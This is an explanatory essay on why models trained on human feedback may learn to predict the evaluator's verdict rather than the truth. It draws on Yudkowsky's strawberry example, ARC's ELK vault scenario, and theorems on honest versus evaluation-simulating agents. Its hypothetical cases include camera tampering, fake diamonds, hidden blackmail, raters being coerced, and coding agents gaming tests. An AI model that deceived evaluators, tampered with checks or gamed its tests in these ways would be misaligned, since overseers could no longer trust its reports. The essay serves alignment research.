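# Keeping the Human Evaluator's Psychology out of Concepts Learned from Feedback

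## How human labels are used to teach a concept, and what can go wrong

Many machine-learning systems learn a concept from examples that people have labelled. To build software that recognises spam, or tumours on a scan, developers usually have people label examples, and a learning algorithm then searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The developers seldom write down a definition. Chatbot developers use a similar method when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbot towards the preferred answers.

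A person's verdict on a case depends on the case, but also on what the person could see, what they knew and how carefully they looked. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper on learning human values by asking people questions, points out that people have limited knowledge and various biases, and that different ways of asking will interact with those biases differently. A capable learner can therefore acquire a concept that includes facts about the labeler. Instead of "strawberry", it may learn "thing this person would take for a strawberry", and the labels may fit both concepts equally well.

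The *target concept* is what the designers want the system to learn. The *evaluator* is the person whose verdicts become training labels, or a substitute for that person, such as another AI model that grades answers. An *evaluator predicate* is a condition about what the evaluator perceives, believes or would do, such as "would take this for a strawberry".

### The strawberry on the pedestal

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small example. Designers want an AI to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam, which a person could do by buying one at the supermarket. They teach it what a strawberry is through examples. User1 places various objects, some of them strawberries, in front of the webcam. User2 watches the scene and presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press labels the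 scene as a positive instance. After training, the AI can produce its own objects and put them in the room, possibly with more feedback from User2.

Giving the two jobs to two people makes the causal history of a label easy to see:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes it to the pedestal → strawberry is on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

*Upstream* means earlier in this chain, towards the farm, and *downstream* means later, towards the recorded label. The designers want to point at the strawberry, and the finger they point with is User2's judgement and her hand on the button. The page's title comes from this comparison.

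The AI has direct access to very little of this chain. A simpler companion page, Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), deals with the webcam alone. The system receives a pattern of pixels, and if it learned a concept about pixels, it could satisfy that concept by putting a picture in front of its webcam. The designers therefore need a concept about the causes of the image, but several such concepts separate the training cases into the same two groups. Yudkowsky lists three rivals to "strawberry": things that come from strawberry farms, things that make User2 think "strawberry", and any chain of events that ends with the button going down.

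Suppose that User1 uses only farm-grown strawberries and obvious non-strawberries, and that User2 makes no mistakes. All four concepts then agree on every training case. They come apart on objects that the AI might produce later:

| Case | Strawberry | From a strawberry farm | Makes User2 think "strawberry" | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm strawberry (training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
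| Lemon (training) | no | no | no | no |
| Realistic plastic strawberry | no | no | yes | yes |
| Small robot that runs to the button and presses it | no | no | no | yes |
| Strawberry the AI assembles from scratch | arguably yes | no | yes | yes |

The plastic strawberry is a *disagreement case*, one in which the evaluator's verdict differs from the truth. The robot is slightly different, because User2 gives no verdict at all. A system that had learned "whatever presses the button" would have a concept about the labelling equipment, which is downstream even of her psychology. In both cases the button gives the designers no warning, because if they or the AI treat a press as the test of whether something is a strawberry, the result is positive. Adding a User3 with an override button doesn't obviously help. It makes the chain longer, and Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could model User3 too,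 and then manipulate or bypass that person.

Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, the parent page on a wiki about AI alignment, keeps the example narrow by setting aside whether the AI mugs someone for the strawberry, what side effects it causes and what philosophers might say about the word. It assumes that people have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is, provided nobody is deliberately trying to fool them, so the trouble does not come from a vague target concept.

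### What it means to fit a model to labels

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a webcam image and returns, for example, a probability that the label is positive. During training, an algorithm compares this output with the actual label, computes a penalty for the mismatch (the loss), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats these steps over many examples. The usual procedure is gradient descent.

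In symbols, let x₁, …, xₙ be the images and y₁, …, yₙ the labels, with 1 for a press and 0 for no press. Training looks for parameters θ that make this sum small:

L(θ) = ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)

Here f_θ(x) is the model's prediction for image x, and ℓ is the penalty for one mismatch. *Fit* is how well a model predicts the labels, whether on the training cases or on held-out cases labelled the same way.

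Let sᵢ stand for whether there really was a strawberry in case i. The sum does not include sᵢ. If sᵢ and yᵢ are equal in every case, a function that tracks strawberries and a function that tracks User2's verdicts can reach the same loss. Held-out data does not distinguish the two functions if User2 also labelled it without mistakes.

Once User2 makes mistakes, the tie can break, usually in favour of the downstream concept. Random slips, such as a finger twitch, matter less because no model can predict them. A *learnable mistake* is an error regular enough that the system's best guess at her verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. For example, if User2 always mistakes one make of plastic strawberry for a real one, that is a learnable mistake for any system that can tell the two apart.

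### Classifiers, policies and reporters

In the comments on the Arbital page, one participant objected that it would be hard to tell which of these problems are real without a rough picture of the whole AI system, including what a "goal" and a "concept" are in it. In the discussion, a concept was defined as something that sorts states of the world, sharply or fuzzily, into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept as one that describes the worlds an agent is trying to bring about. It was also conceded that the notion of a separate goal is harder to define in a neural network trained by reinforcement. The objection is fair, because developers use human verdicts to train at least three kinds of system, and "it learned the wrong concept" means something different for each.

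A **classifier** takes a case and returns a verdict. If developers use its output to score another system's behaviour, they call it a **reward model**. The learned concept is comparatively explicit, since anyone can test the classifier on new cases and see where its boundary lies. A misplaced boundary may do little harm until another system starts searching for cases that score highly.

A **policy** takes a situation and returns an action, and developers reward it according to the evaluator's verdicts on what it did. It may have no internal component that stands for "strawberry", but we can still ask whether its behaviour tends towards real strawberries or towards approving evaluators. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a deliberately silly example in which a system called Cakey is trained by baking cakes and receiving a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious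 they are. Once it is clever enough, it launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. A comment under Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) mentions a real and much less dramatic precedent, a robot hand that only looked as though it was grasping the right object.

A **reporter** is the part of an AI system that answers questions. In his post, Christiano imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired the owner $1,000. Its developers train the reporter on questions that people can reliably answer, and hope it will then report whatever the system's model of the world contains. If the system buys a stock because it predicts a merger announcement, the reporter should tell the owner about the merger. It fails if it instead gives an answer that the owner would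 find convincing but that contradicts the system's own predictions.

### The vault with the unreliable camera

The 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano and colleagues is about reporters. Its running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

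The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and say whether the result seems good. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos score well. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. At this stage the example is an ordinary reward-model problem, in which a video that looks right plays the same role as the plastic strawberry.

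An owner could install more cameras and hire more attentive watchers. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They would also rather avoid a world in which powerful AI systems are searching for ways to fool people.

To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The developers' alternative is to try to extract that information with a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for human watchers to notice.

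At least two quite different reporters would do well in that training. One, the *direct translator*, reports what is true according to the system's own model of the world. The predictor might, for example, have a separate variable for what is at each position in space, while a person thinks in terms of one variable, the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the positions, finds the diamond and picks the matching value.

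An *evaluation simulator*, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what the evaluator would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. In their wording, it fills in what the human *would* believe, while the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe.

The simulator and the direct translator give identical answers on the easy scenarios. The center's later page on *ELK prize results* contrasts them using two worlds where the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is present in only one. The simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "Yes" where the diamond is present and "No" where it is missing.

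To imitate a person's conclusions, the simulator needs some account of how people form beliefs from a video. Researchers can also write down such an account as a *human belief model*, which describes what the evaluator believes happened, given what they observed. One proposed remedy uses this model to correct for mistaken verdicts.

An earlier version of the two reporters appears in Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). People watch a stretch of video and answer questions about what happened afterwards, and a model trains on the triples of video, question and answer. An "intended" model translates its picture of the world into language. An "instrumental" model predicts what answer the labelling process would produce, so its answers could hide the fact that someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow if the labellers would miss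 it. In the companion post, Christiano uses "instrumental" more broadly for any policy that answers well only because good answers lower the loss, which includes the evaluation simulator.

### How the two versions correspond

| | Strawberry (Yudkowsky) | Vault (Christiano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | a strawberry is on the pedestal | the diamond is in the vault |
| Evaluator | User2 | a person who watches the video |
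| Label | the button press | the person's answer to a question |
| Evaluator predicate | User2 would take this for a strawberry | a person who saw this video would say the diamond is there |
| Disagreement case | plastic strawberry | fake diamond, or a camera that someone has tampered with |

Christiano and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's page as a discussion of essentially the same counterexample. They also say that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deserve significant credit for taking an interest in the surrounding problem, called ontology identification, long before they did. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement that accompanied the 2021 work, describes this problem of learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

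One difference between the two versions concerns the strawberry itself. If an AI made a strawberry from scratch, Christiano and colleagues would not require the reporter to say whether it was really a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. They would ask how the object came to be there, and keep asking, until the history either reached an ordinary strawberry plant that existed before the AI did anything strange or became something no person could follow. This makes "comes from a strawberry farm" seem a somewhat more reasonable concept. Yudkowsky lists it as a wrong concept that happens to match the labels, but a person worried about counterfeits may care a good deal about where the fruit grew.

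Yudkowsky also differs from Christiano and colleagues on why an evaluator predicate would have an advantage. Yudkowsky emphasizes labels that contain mistakes and an AI whose model of the world already includes User2. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume labels without mistakes. They worry that when two reporters have the same loss, the learning algorithm's built-in biases determine which one it finds, and that simulating a person could be simpler than translating a very large and alien model of the world, even for a reporter that has to learn about people by itself. They do not claim that training would always produce the simulator, only that it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find.

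## Why the best-fitting concept includes the evaluator

### The argument from the causal chain

Yudkowsky expects an evaluator predicate to predict the labels better than the target concept because a label is the last link in the causal chain. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether the object is a strawberry affects what User2 sees, which affects what she concludes, which affects whether she presses the button.
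2. A concept about a late link therefore already reflects the earlier ones. If strawberries usually lead User2 to press the button, then most strawberries fall under "things that make User2 press the button", and nobody needs to add a clause about strawberries.
3. A concept about an early link cannot reflect what happens later. "Is a strawberry" puts a lemon and a convincing plastic fake in the same group, although User2 reacts to them very differently.
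4. A learner that aims only to predict the labels, and that understands the whole chain, therefore does best with a concept about the far end of it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with an accident. User2 slips on a banana peel, and her finger hits the button that labels a scarf as a strawberry. A fact about the control-room floor explains that press, while no fact about strawberries, farms or even User2's psychology does. A system that maximises accuracy would have to take the floor into account.

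Information theory gives an exact version of steps 2 and 3. Let S be whether there is a strawberry, E the evaluator's verdict and Y the recorded label. H(Y | E) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the verdict. If S affects Y only through E, then

H(Y | E) = H(Y | E, S) ≤ H(Y | S)

The equality holds because the truth about the strawberry adds no information about the label once the verdict is known. The inequality holds because extra information never raises average uncertainty. User2's verdict therefore predicts the label as well as or better than the truth does.

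Yudkowsky says the argument applies only if the AI is smart enough to understand the later links. If a system understands strawberries during development but not yet User2's psychology, "strawberry" is at first the best concept available to it. The evaluator predicate becomes a better fit once the system is more capable, which may happen after the designers have finished checking its behaviour.

### A thousand labelled cases

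An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. User1 shows User2 1,000 objects, and she labels them like this:

| Object | Cases | Button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 600 | 600 |
| Obvious non-strawberry | 360 | 0 |
| Plastic fake | 40 | 36 |

"Is a strawberry" correctly predicts 964 of the 1,000 labels and is wrong about the 36 fakes that fooled User2. "Looks like a strawberry to an ordinary viewer" correctly predicts 996, because it predicts a press for all 640 strawberries and fakes and is wrong only about the four fakes that she saw through.

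Counting correct predictions ignores how confident each prediction was, and developers usually train classifiers on log loss instead. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. Suppose each concept has two probabilities of a press, one for objects that fall under it and one for everything else, both fitted to these labels.

With "is a strawberry", the 600 strawberries get a probability of 1 and cost nothing. User2 pressed for 36 of the other 400 objects, so they all get a probability of 0.09:

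36 × (−ln 0.09) + 364 × (−ln 0.91) ≈ 86.7 + 34.3 = 121.0 nats

With "looks like one", the 360 obvious non-strawberries cost nothing. User2 pressed for 636 of the other 640 objects, a probability of 0.99375:

636 × (−ln 0.99375) + 4 × (−ln 0.00625) ≈ 4.0 + 20.3 = 24.3 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so the gap of 96.7 nats is about 140 bits. One standard way to weigh fit against simplicity is to add the bits needed to state a concept to the bits needed to state the labels once the concept is known. The concept with the lower total wins, which means "looks like one" beats "is a strawberry" unless it takes about 140 more bits to state.

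That is roughly 18 characters of plain text. Describing human vision from scratch would take far more, so a system with no model of people might well do better with "is a strawberry". But Yudkowsky assumes the system already has a model that predicts how people see things, and such a system needs only a short pointer to that model.

The gap also grows with the amount of data. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, it is about 1,400 bits, while the number of bits needed to state the concept stays the same. A fixed simplicity penalty, which researchers have considered as a remedy, therefore protects less as the dataset grows. If the training set contained a single fake and User2 pressed for it, the gap would be about 10 bits.

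A concept specific to User2 can fit the labels even better than "looks like one to an ordinary viewer". Suppose the four fakes that User2 recognised all had a visible seam, and she always checks for seams. Then "User2 would take this for a strawberry" predicts all 1,000 labels and saves the remaining 24 nats, or 35 bits. In this example, most of the benefit comes from accounting for how things look to an ordinary viewer, and knowing User2's personal habits adds less.

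The example shows only that some rival fits better than "is a strawberry", and that rival does not have to be about a person. "Strawberry or plastic fake" also predicts 996 labels, so with only one kind of fake, a learner could treat it as an exception and leave the evaluator out. An evaluator predicate becomes more attractive when the mistakes are varied, because "looks like a strawberry" covers wax strawberries, painted stones and good photographs, each of which would otherwise need its own exception.

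### Held-out data repeats the ranking

Developers normally check a model on cases kept out of training. Suppose User1 collects another 1,000 objects in the same mix and User2 labels them in the same way. On average, "is a strawberry" again matches 964 of the labels and "looks like one" matches 996. If somebody cut every object open and recorded what it was, "is a strawberry" would match all 1,000 labels and "looks like one" would match 960. The ranking would reverse only because the developers had found a better source of labels.

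Statisticians and computer scientists knew about this problem well before anyone connected it to advanced AI. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, warn that some learning methods may fit systematic errors and that this can be hard to detect. If one mechanism labelled all the data, the test set has the same systematic errors as the training set, so high test accuracy may only mean that the model has fitted those errors well.

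Their own method for cleaning data also has trouble with errors of this kind. It trains several classifiers on part of the data, uses them to predict the other labels, and discards cases where most or all of the predictions differ from the recorded label. Brodley and Friedl found that this significantly improved accuracy at noise levels of up to 30%, in experiments where they added the wrong labels themselves. In the strawberry example, classifiers trained on User2's labels could learn to predict a press for anything that looks like a strawberry. They would then mispredict the four fakes she labelled correctly, so the filter would delete those four and keep the 36 errors.

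Leaving out all the fakes makes the two concepts tie, as they do when User2 makes no mistakes. Both have a log loss of zero on the remaining 960 objects.

### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

Now suppose User2 recognises every fake, but accidentally presses the button for a random 36 of the 400 objects that are not strawberries. There are as many wrong labels as before. "Is a strawberry" still predicts 964 of the labels correctly, with a log loss of 121 nats. A concept about what User2 believes sorts the objects into the same two groups, so it has the same loss. "Looks like one to an ordinary viewer" now does worse and predicts only about 931 correctly, because User2 presses the button for very few of the fakes.

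A flexible model could memorise the 36 slips during training, but this would not help it with new cases, where User2 slips on different objects. Testing on held-out data would therefore reveal the overfitting here.

With enough data and understanding, a concept about the end of the chain never fits the labels worse than the target concept, but it fits better only if the labels differ from the truth in a way the system can predict. Yudkowsky writes that for a system with enough understanding, the best model of the labels will "always" be whatever makes someone press the button, and Christiano and colleagues write that if the human ever makes a mistake, the learning process would prefer the human simulator. Both claims need this qualification. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano is more careful and refers to "predictable errors in the training data".

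Whether an error is predictable depends partly on what data the learner has. The slip on the banana peel is noise to a system with one webcam pointed at the pedestal, but a system that also has a camera in the control room could use the peel to help predict the error. Similarly, errors from tiredness might look like noise until the data includes the time of day.

Research on human labelling offers a finer breakdown. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing. When person i labels case j on occasion t, they write the recorded label as

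Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the correct label. β_j is error from the case itself, such as an ambiguous sentence or a blurred image. ρ_i is error from the person's stable traits, such as a lack of medical training or a tendency to favour one answer. σ_ijt is error from passing circumstances, such as fatigue, hunger or a noisy room. In the strawberry example, a good plastic fake has a large β, a User2 who says yes too readily has a large ρ, and a slip of the finger is part of σ.

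The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people and combine their answers. Averaging over many people shrinks the σ terms towards zero and reduces the ρ terms to whatever tendency the group shares, but it does not change β_j. If ten people look at the same convincing fake through the same webcam, most will probably make the same mistake. Averaging may even make an evaluator predicate easier to learn, because an ordinary viewer's verdicts are more regular than those of one tired person.

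Systematic errors of this kind occur in real data. Chew and colleagues extended their model to allow for more than one valid reading, then applied it to a dataset in which several people judged how one sentence relates to another. They found evidence for every source of variation in the model, including the case's difficulty and the labeller's tendencies. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human label errors correlate with the input text, so models may learn them during training. Experiments that flip labels at random would not reveal this effect.

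An evaluator's psychology can affect which concept fits best even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways, so a system that has to reproduce a person's answer must predict which wording that person would choose. This takes a fairly good understanding of how the person thinks. Christiano agreed that the training would have to "do something clever", and suggested penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than another.

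### The same argument in a causal influence diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the informal argument into theorems about systems that answer questions. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the score that training tries to maximise. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first directly influences the second. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker has the information at the arrow's start.

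The running example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine influences these measurements, so a good system can make an informed guess about it. But the developers never observe sunshine, so they cannot reward an answer for matching it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

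Friedl and colleagues call such a variable *latent* for the developers. It can be latent even when they receive the same raw data as the AI. For example, a drone might send its laser scans to a human operator who cannot interpret them, while the AI can use them to determine the shapes and distances of nearby objects.

For the strawberry, with an explicit evaluator, the relevant part of the diagram looks like this:

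strawberry present (S) → User2's verdict (E) → score (U) ← system's answer (D)

The system also receives observations o, such as the webcam image, before it answers. Its score is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The truth about the strawberry affects the score only through User2.

#### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the fact, and *honest* if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability, given its model of the world and what it has observed. They represent a system's beliefs as a causal model and do not take a position on whether the system has a mind.

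They illustrate the difference with football referees ruling on offside. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes. When he overrules a correct call, he is also honest but not truthful. The first referee lacks information, while the second has a bad model of the world.

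Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system without either problem. Their proof uses a *robustly capable* agent, one that chooses the best policy under every change in circumstances. If a weather station's wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", such an agent ignores it and relies on the other measurements. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent close to this standard must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. The errors in the model's probabilities shrink in proportion to the most expected score that the agent loses compared with the best policy.

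Suppose also that the observations determine the answer, so that a correct model would give it probability 1. Once the agent's error is below one half, its best guess is the true answer, so reporting its best guess is the same as reporting the truth.

This result offers developers some hope. They usually can't look up what a system believes, but they can reward true answers. Similarly, if a referee is rewarded only for calls that an infallible video check confirms, his best policy is to report what he thinks happened. But User2, unlike the video check, can make mistakes.

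#### When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues count a mistake by User2 as learnable if, for some distribution of cases in training and some question,

the most probable value of E given o ≠ the most probable value of S given o

In the 1,000-case example, suppose the system can recognise plastic. When it sees a fake, the probability that User2 will say yes is 0.9, and the probability that there is a strawberry is zero. The system's best guess about User2's answer therefore differs from its best guess about whether there is a strawberry, so this is a learnable mistake.

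A less capable system might not be able to tell the fakes from real strawberries. Of the 640 objects that look like strawberries to it, about 94% are real and User2 says "yes" to about 99%. The system's best guess is "yes" both for whether such an object is a strawberry and for whether User2 will call it one, so it cannot learn User2's mistake from this data. A dataset that is harmless for this system can therefore be harmful for a more capable one, much as Yudkowsky's capability condition would suggest.

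The definition concerns best guesses, so an evaluator's mistake affects the result only if she makes it more than half the time. If User2 fell for only 16 of the 40 fakes, and nothing showed which 16, the best guess for each fake would be that she says no. A system that must give a single answer would then do best by telling the truth. A system trained on log loss would still gain from modelling her, because separate probabilities for strawberries, fakes and other objects give a loss of about 27 nats, compared with about 67 for "is a strawberry". The theorems cover only single answers, so they leave out this weaker incentive.

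By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The score depends on whether the answer matches User2's verdict, so the best answer is always her most probable verdict. For a recognisable fake, "yes" scores 0.9 on average and "no" scores 0.1, so a robustly capable agent answers "yes". Its model of the world is accurate, by the earlier result, so it does not believe that there is a strawberry, and its answer is dishonest.

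Two of the theorem's conditions limit where it applies. The best policy must change when the facts change, and the system's decision must not affect the world in ways that feed back into the score. An AI that only answers questions can meet the second condition, but the AI in Yudkowsky's example can't once it starts making its own strawberries, because it then influences what User2 sees. Friedl and colleagues note that other researchers have partly extended the Richens and Everitt result to such cases.

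The word "every" in the theorem also depends heavily on exact optimality. In the 1,000-case example, an honest system would earn 964 points, and one that answered "yes" to every fake would earn 996. The theorem rules out the honest system because its score is below the maximum, but real training does not reach the maximum either. A developer who stopped training at 960 points could end up with either system.

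The proof also doesn't fully establish that the system is an "evaluation simulator". The version in the appendix assumes optimal behaviour only on the training distributions. Under that assumption, the system must say "yes" to the fakes that appeared in training, but it could do so by using the concept "strawberry or plastic fake". It would then give some dishonest answers without simulating User2 in new situations. Concluding that it simulates her everywhere requires the further assumption that it maximises the match with her verdict everywhere.

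Christiano and colleagues had set labelling errors aside partly because they thought a training method that could robustly produce the direct translator from perfect labels would probably tolerate a few errors. In the 1,000-case example, a feature of training that favoured "is a strawberry" by more than 140 bits would outweigh the 36 mistakes. Theorem 5.1 does not rule this out, since a learner that trades fit against another preference no longer maximises the score perfectly. If the same proportion of labels stayed wrong, the required margin would grow with the dataset.

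#### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Developers might respond by collecting only labels they can verify. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. Every verdict in training is right, but the system later evaluates code with subtle faults that the engineer would miss. The policies "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" both matched every training verdict, but they give different answers about the new code.

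Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some on another distribution. In this case, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two possible goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards matching the evaluator's answer. With a perfect evaluator, the same policies are optimal for both goals throughout training. Friedl and colleagues then consider an agent that pursues the second goal in all circumstances, including unfamiliar ones. It performs as well as an honest agent in training, so an indifferent strategy can't rule it out. In a case that would fool the evaluator, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

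They derive this from a more general lemma about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The lemma applies whenever the best behaviour for two goals is the same in every training situation but very different elsewhere.

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, training may output either one. With that definition the theorem follows fairly easily, but the "may" in it doesn't specify a probability. The theorem would hold whether training produced the evaluation simulator nine times in ten or once in a billion runs, provided the developers couldn't rule it out.

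The abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem supports this only if the strategy is also assumed to be indifferent. An algorithm can use only behaviour and still tend towards one of two equally good agents, perhaps because one is simpler to represent. If researchers discovered that this tendency was reliable, the strategy would stop being indifferent even though the training hadn't changed.

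Friedl and colleagues make other assumptions that are generous to the developers. Their evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only when it lacks information, which they acknowledge is too optimistic. They also assume that the system and the developers use the same set of variables, so that "Is there a strawberry?" refers to something the system already represents. The danger in Theorem 5.2 therefore remains even if the difficult problem of translating between an AI's concepts and a person's is already solved. But the shared variables also remove one of the main reasons Christiano and colleagues gave for expecting training to produce an evaluation simulator, which was that it could be simpler than a translation from a very alien model of the world. The theorem shows that an honest agent and an evaluation simulator can do equally well, but any reason to expect training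 to favor one of them has to come from elsewhere.

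## How likely training is to select the evaluator's verdict over the intended concept

Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues assumes perfect optimisation, but developers train one particular network for a limited time on limited data. It may end up following the target concept, the evaluator's verdict, a mixture of the two, or something else. Nobody has a formula for the odds, but most of the arguments turn on six features of the system and its training:

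| Feature | The evaluator's verdict is more likely to win when |
|---|---|
| How often verdict and truth differ | the training data contains many disagreement cases |
| How regular the errors are | the same kinds of case fool the evaluator each time |
| How well the system can model the evaluator | it already knows a lot about people, or about automated graders |
| Which concept is simpler | the system can express "what the evaluator would say" briefly, in terms it already uses |
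| Which concept it learns first | it understands the evaluator before feedback shapes its behaviour |
| How hard something optimises | training goes on long enough to reward small differences in score |

A spam filter that a small company trains once on a few thousand careful labels will probably learn something close to "spam", because the labels contain few errors to learn from and the filter has no information about who labelled the messages. Spammers will still search for messages that slip past it. A coding agent that a laboratory trains for months against automated tests is much more likely to learn to pass the tests rather than to write correct code. The tests have regular flaws, the underlying language model was trained on a lot of text about tests and graders, and the agent gets a huge number of attempts.

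### Having a concept and pursuing it

Yudkowsky restated his argument about labels in point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictive explanation of their answers is a psychological concept that correctly predicts high scores for the cases that fool them. He adds that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised whatever the ratings refer to would kill the raters.

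Neither claim is about what training will produce. The claim about prediction concerns fit, and the claim about death applies only to an AI that maximises ratings. Yudkowsky's own point 16 gives a reason to doubt that training would produce such an AI. He argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not create a system that represents that function and keeps pursuing it in new circumstances. His evidence is that natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't explicitly pursue that goal.

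Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth discussed point 20 in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asked why a reward model that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" would be catastrophic. Wentworth noted that point 20 alone is compatible with a very happy outcome, in which developers train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more of the happy kind, and get it. He does not expect that outcome, but his reasons go beyond point 20.

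Wentworth splits "Does the AI learn a human-like concept of happiness?" into two questions:

- Does the AI organise some of its thinking around such a concept?
- Does an internal planning process use that concept as its target and drive the AI's behaviour?

He would guess that the AI learns the intended concept from unlabelled data, because it is useful for understanding the world, but does not end up pursuing it. Feedback shapes what the AI pursues, and in any training case where happiness and ratings differ, pursuing ratings is rewarded more. He therefore expects the AI to end up pursuing its own concept of the rating process. In the strawberry example, the AI could know exactly what a strawberry is and still plan around User2's button. Researchers who found the strawberry concept by probing the AI's internal states would not yet know what the AI was pursuing.

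The size of this advantage depends on how often ratings mislead, and Wentworth thinks they do so constantly. He says that queues took up 95% of his time during a day at a theme park but make up about 30% of his memory of it. People also misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. These errors are regular enough for an AI to learn. A system that managed a theme park and was rewarded based on exit surveys would earn more reward by adding memorable moments than by shortening the queues.

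Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky would answer no to both questions and expect the AI to pursue some alien concept. So two people who agree about which concept best predicts the ratings can disagree about whether an AI would pursue it.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputes the inference that an AI will pursue whatever earns reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he writes that reward "is not, in general, that-which-is-optimized by RL [reinforcement learning] agents". Reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, they strengthen its routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. On this view, a robot that earned button presses with real strawberries could learn to seek strawberries, even if the button was imperfect. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one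 hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner concludes that developers don't need an objective that would be safe for a smart agent to maximise directly.

This is more reassuring about policies than about classifiers. A policy is rewarded only for things it has tried, so if it never produces a plastic strawberry, User2's tendency to be fooled by plastic never affects it. A classifier trained on the 1,000 labelled objects is trained on all 36 fakes that fooled her, and each one pushes its output towards "yes". A reporter has the same problem whenever its training questions include some that the evaluator gets wrong.

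### Which concept comes first

Wentworth described several ways an AI that pursues high ratings could go wrong after deployment. In one, it locks the raters into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objected that training should penalise this, since raters would give any simulated attempt a terrible score.

Wentworth's answer assumes that the AI has a detailed model of its own training. In a simulation, the AI works out that trapping the simulated raters would earn a bad rating from the real people watching. It refrains, and training reinforces the reasoning behind that choice. After deployment, the AI concludes by the same reasoning that trapping the real raters would produce excellent ratings. It doesn't have to plan ahead during training or try to deceive anyone.

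Tyre doubted that an AI would understand its training well enough, early enough, for this to matter. At first, a system would learn separately that stabbing people is bad and that shooting them is bad, and might generalise to "violating a person's bodily autonomy is bad". He thought this idea would be much easier to reach than a theory of the raters, so it could shape the system's motivations first, and some of it might survive once the system did understand the raters.

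He also noticed that his hope depends on the system generalising a moderate amount. A system that generalises too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but not learn the same about birch-handled ones. A system that generalises all the way treats each rating as evidence about the rating process and doesn't learn the lesson about bodily autonomy.

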